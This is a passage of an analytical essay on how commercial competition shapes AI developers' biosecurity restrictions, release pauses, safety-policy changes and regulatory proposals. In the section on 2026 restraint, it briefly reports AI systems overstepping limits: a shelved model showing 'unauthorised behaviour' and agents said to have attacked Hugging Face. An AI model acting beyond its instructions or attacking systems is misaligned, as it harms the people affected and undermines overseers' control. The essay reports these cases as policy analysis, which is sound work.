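The table shows how much more a company earns by leaving its model unrestricted. A negative number means the company earns more by restricting the model, whatever its rival does.

| Change to the game | Gain from leaving the model unrestricted |
|---|---|
| None | 5 + 20 − 10 = 15 |
| Liability adds 20 to the company's share of the damage | 5 + 20 − 30 = −5 |
| Customers value vetting, so only 4 of profit moves to an unrestricted rival | 5 + 4 − 10 = −1 |
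| A common rule fines a company 30 for an unrestricted release | 5 + 20 − 10 − 30 = −15 |

Liability makes a developer pay for more of the damage it causes, but it has limits in a catastrophe. Anthropic warned investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so claims beyond that amount add no deterrence. A court would also have to connect an outbreak to a particular model. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but does not think it is enough without regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

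Some customers may prefer a service that vets them, or at least not mind one. Amodei said in June that drug companies already have their own protocols for dangerous biological material and that trusted access programmes could "piggyback on those protocols", The Irish Times reported. These companies should therefore be fairly easy to vet. A small laboratory without such protocols has more reason to choose a supplier that doesn't vet its customers.

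Amodei also argues that a good reputation brings rewards, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and Mowshowitz points out that applicants may praise a practice because they want to seem like a good fit for Anthropic.

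A common rule raises each company's profit from 80 to 95, so a company can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. DNA manufacturers that screen their orders have asked for a law requiring screening partly for this reason. Companies cannot easily make such a rule themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. A rule also applies to only some companies. If a developer abroad publishes an equally capable model, the companies that follow the rule still lose customers and the public is still in danger.

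Competing companies also face the same choice with each new model. Suppose both restrict at first, and each will stop restricting if the other does. The first to stop gains 15 in the first year and loses 15 in every later year, so it is worse off by the third year. Both therefore have a reason to keep restricting, provided each can see what the other is doing.

Anthropic made such an offer in June 2026, saying it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded outside evaluators, who could verify a pause. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given these evaluators the full employee-like access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

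### Evidence that would support the argument

The clearest evidence that competition erodes safeguards would be a company weakening one soon after a rival released a less restricted product. Even then, the company might have acted because it found the safeguard too strict, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology restrictions in August. The fall in GPT-5.5's refusal rate on risky biology questions looks more like erosion, but test scores don't show why the rate fell.

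Competition may have more effect on when companies launch their models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei had called for slower progress. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* noted that the launch also followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. A quick launch can leave less time to test safeguards, though it does not in itself weaken them.

A company that knowingly gave up revenue for safety would be evidence against the view that competition erodes caution. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes a possible example from the summer of 2022, when Amodei decided to keep testing the first version of Claude instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, although Amodei could not have known how popular chatbots would become. It also did not prevent the race he had hoped to avoid. In other cases,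 a company may hold a model back because it is unreliable or too expensive to run, and then present the delay as caution.

Competition might also explain why companies make different release decisions, if those in the lead restrict more than those trying to catch up. Many developers behind the leaders have published open weights, which fits this explanation. But they may have done so because they have fewer safety staff, face different national rules, or depend on wide adoption of their models. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss doesn't fit the pattern, because OpenAI was not behind at the time.

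The team that built ESM3 is a better comparison because its market position changed when it moved to a non-profit, while many of its members stayed the same. The team also shifted to open release, which suggests that commercial pressure had favoured restriction.

### What safety policies allow when a rival moves

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all made parts of their safety policies depend on what other developers do.

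OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

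OpenAI's reason is a version of the marginal-risk argument. The company included the final condition to avoid a race to the bottom. Two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But a single careless developer could still bring OpenAI's standard down to just above that developer's. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the overall risk had changed, though its duty to announce any change to its standard would at least alert outsiders.

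Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because the measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It did not specify how many others must act or how similar their measures must be. Helen King's promise about critical capability levels is firmer, but she made it in an interview. Her colleague Owen Larter told Axios that the leading companies agree on the need for rigorous testing before release, but they could still disagree about whether to release a model after testing it.

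In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It weakened the promise in October 2024 by adding a footnote that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

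*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He described the change as a renewed commitment to safety, reasoning that one company's pause achieves little while the rest of the industry continues.

This is the clearest case of a company weakening a safety promise and citing competition as the reason, but the company's biology safeguards did not weaken at the same time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic introduced because of biological and similar weapons, should continue to apply to its models. Four months later, Anthropic restricted far more biology in Fable 5 than it had in earlier models.

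Critics still thought Anthropic had given up something important. Tech Trenches argued that the company had removed the one line that could have prevented a release and substituted public goals on which it grades itself. Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He saw more value in its regular risk reports and in the power of senior executives, the board and Anthropic's trust to veto major advances.

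Anthropic had changed an earlier promise without citing its rivals. In 2023 it promised to define the safety level above ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it had defined capability thresholds for the next level but not the detailed warning tests it had also promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision. A company may also drop a promise because it is hard to keep, so competition cannot explain every change.

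### Restraint that cost money in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all held back advanced models in 2026, but biology was clearly a reason in only one of the main cases.

| Decision | Company's reason | Was biology a reason? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws | No, the concern was cybersecurity | A related model, Fable 5, went on general release in June |
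| June: Anthropic restricted biology in Fable 5 | Possible misuse of advanced research | Yes | Anthropic loosened the limits on everyday questions in August |
| September: OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | No, the concern was alignment | OpenAI continued to sell other models |
| September: Google limited early access to Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unclear | The model was still under evaluation in late October |
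| November: Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model | Security of the weights, and alignment | Only indirectly, since a thief could run a stolen model without biology filters | Anthropic plans to start in January |
| November: Anthropic announced a pause in general releases of new frontier models | The need to detect misuse better | Possibly, as one kind of misuse | Anthropic set no end date |

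OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence of what it would do about a biological risk. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that researchers at OpenAI had raised safety concerns about the model. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, particularly after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Customers suffer when a model misbehaves on their computers, whereas most victims of a biological attack would never have bought anything from the developer, so customers have less reason to demand protection against such an attack.

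Withholding Mythos probably weakened Anthropic's competitive position. In a Reuters report quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei claimed that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

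According to Anthropic's sales figures, its new models have recently earned much of their revenue within a six-month period. A six-week delay could shorten that period by as much as six weeks, or almost a quarter, if a rival still launched a better model on its planned date. Anthropic would lose less if its rivals also slowed down.

Anthropic had already disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, so it did not invent that explanation for the November essay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, a large commitment to make just to disguise a late project. Both facts count against some critics' suspicion that Anthropic simply missed its schedule and called the delay caution, although ordinary delays may have played some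 part.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Many things affect a share price, and investors could already have read about a delay in the prospectus. Still, the rise meant that Anthropic was under little immediate pressure from the stock market to reverse its decision.

The pause in general releases is harder to assess. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause affects some of Anthropic's frontier models and will last until the company is better at detecting and preventing misuse. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not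 pausing." Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement, so it had new products to sell in the meantime.

Anthropic was more cautious in its prospectus about acting alone. It warned that people could misuse AI to design biological weapons and listed trusted access among its protections, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that did not adopt them. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but wanted any further measures to pace development to apply across the industry.

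A company can face legal claims for misleading investors, so its prospectus is useful for checking what its executives say in essays. In November Anthropic went somewhat further than Mowshowitz had expected by adopting a rule it describes as experimental. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

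### The charge of regulatory capture

Grande (2026) reported in Law360 that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules on 30 November, citing their companies' recent pauses. Anthropic's Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to let regulators block a model's training or release. He also proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

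Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that such rules would let established companies write the law and shut others out. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had responded to Amodei's September essay by warning against a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the United States of seeking "regulatory monopolies".

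This charge has some merit because fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that complying with a new law costs every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic, which had revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would pay 40%. A rule that required developers to monitor users would be even harder on developers that publish open weights.

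Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. His proposals would give regulators power over Anthropic's models. He also opposes a federal law that would broadly prevent states from setting stricter rules, and he argues that a company should remain liable for harm even if it complies with AI legislation. A company that wanted only to protect itself would have good reason to take the opposite position on both issues.

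The waiting period would give companies that had fallen behind time to catch up, while keeping the leader from using its best model to extend its lead. One critic on X accused Anthropic of asking for "a government speed limit" so that it could catch up. Anthropic's position is not secure enough to rule this motive out, since Google claims that its Gemini 4 Neon model, released on 18 November, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

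A company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good. In the two-company game, a common rule raises both companies' profits and protects the public. The charge of self-interest becomes more serious if the rule excludes a third developer whose model is no more dangerous than theirs. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of such exclusion by basing duties on a model's tested abilities and by paying for shared testing and vetting services that small developers could use.

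They would also need a regulator that can refuse the companies it oversees. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body funded by the industry, staffed by technical experts and answerable to the US government, according to Axios. Industry funding would provide money and expertise quickly, but it could make the body reluctant to block its largest funders' models. Mowshowitz worries that companies could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without becoming any safer.

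In biology, lawmakers could also turn one company's mistake into a rule for everyone. An anonymous biologist, writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, asked readers to imagine a law that required every new model to have Fable 5's original safeguards. Such a law would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic decided within two months that those safeguards were too broad. A law could have kept them in place much longer, so it would be safer for lawmakers to set the level of protection and let developers improve the method.

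### The eight cases compared

| Case | Who decided | Stated reason | Commercial interest | What they restricted | How long it held | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind | Mainly to protect Isomorphic's drug business | Strong, in favour of restriction | Code, weights, new drug-like molecules and commercial use | Six months for academics who wanted the weights; the commercial ban on the weights continues | Internal reviewers and consulted experts, with no published test results |
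| Evo 2 and ESM3 | The Arc Institute and EvolutionaryScale | Safety | Little interest in virus data; EvolutionaryScale sold API access | Virus training data, and the larger ESM3 models | Others can partly undo the exclusion in Evo 2; the ESM3 team gave newer models away from May 2026 | The developers, plus outsiders who tested Evo 2 |
| Joint pledges | Each scientist or company that signed | Responsible development | A good reputation at little cost | Mostly conduct, with few limits on products | Since 2023 for AI companies and 2024 for protein designers | Mostly the signatories; outsiders scored the AI companies |
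| DNA screening | Members of the manufacturers' consortium | To stop dangerous orders | Checks cost money, and careless rivals can undercut them | Risky sequences and unverified customers | Since 2009 | Mostly the manufacturers; the new US policy adds government tests |
| Microsoft's protein study | Microsoft and its partners, then IBBIS | To prevent people from evading screening | Slight | Protein sequences, results and code | Secrecy about the flaw lasted about 14 months; limits on the data continue | An expert committee at IBBIS |
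| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | To give verified scientists a more capable model | Strong, since each approval can bring a sale | Access for organisations that OpenAI has not vetted | The US-only limit lasted less than two months; vetting continues | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Possible misuse of advanced biology | Lost sales, but an advantage for its own drug research | Nearly all biology at first, then mainly professional research | Two months for everyday questions; longer for research | Anthropic, with US government involvement in the access programme |
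| Open general-purpose models | Each developer | OpenAI judged that gpt-oss remained below High | Wider adoption, in exchange for some control | Some training data in gpt-oss, but little after release | Refusals last until a user removes them | METR reviewed OpenAI's methods; most developers disclosed much less |

The effect of commercial interest depended on what a company sold. Google DeepMind's link to a drug business gave it a reason to restrict access, while OpenAI's sales to scientists gave it a reason to widen access. Anthropic has both kinds of commercial interest.

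Developers found it easiest to restrict what few customers would have paid for, such as virus data and toxin sequences. Fable 5 is the main exception, because paying scientists wanted the abilities that Anthropic withheld. Anthropic's decision is the strongest evidence in these cases that a developer will accept a commercial cost for biological safety, although other customers were still buying the model.

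DNA screening does not easily fit the simplest version of the game. Members of the consortium have had a reason to abandon their checks since 2009, yet the consortium has survived and grown. Some of their customers need a supplier that screens, and members deal with one another year after year, as in the repeated version of the game. But test purchases have found poor screening at some companies that claim to screen, so competition may have lowered the quality of the checks without causing anyone to leave the consortium.

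The same thing could happen to vetting for AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish so little about how their vetting works in practice that either company could lower its standards to win a customer without changing its written policy, and outsiders probably wouldn't notice.
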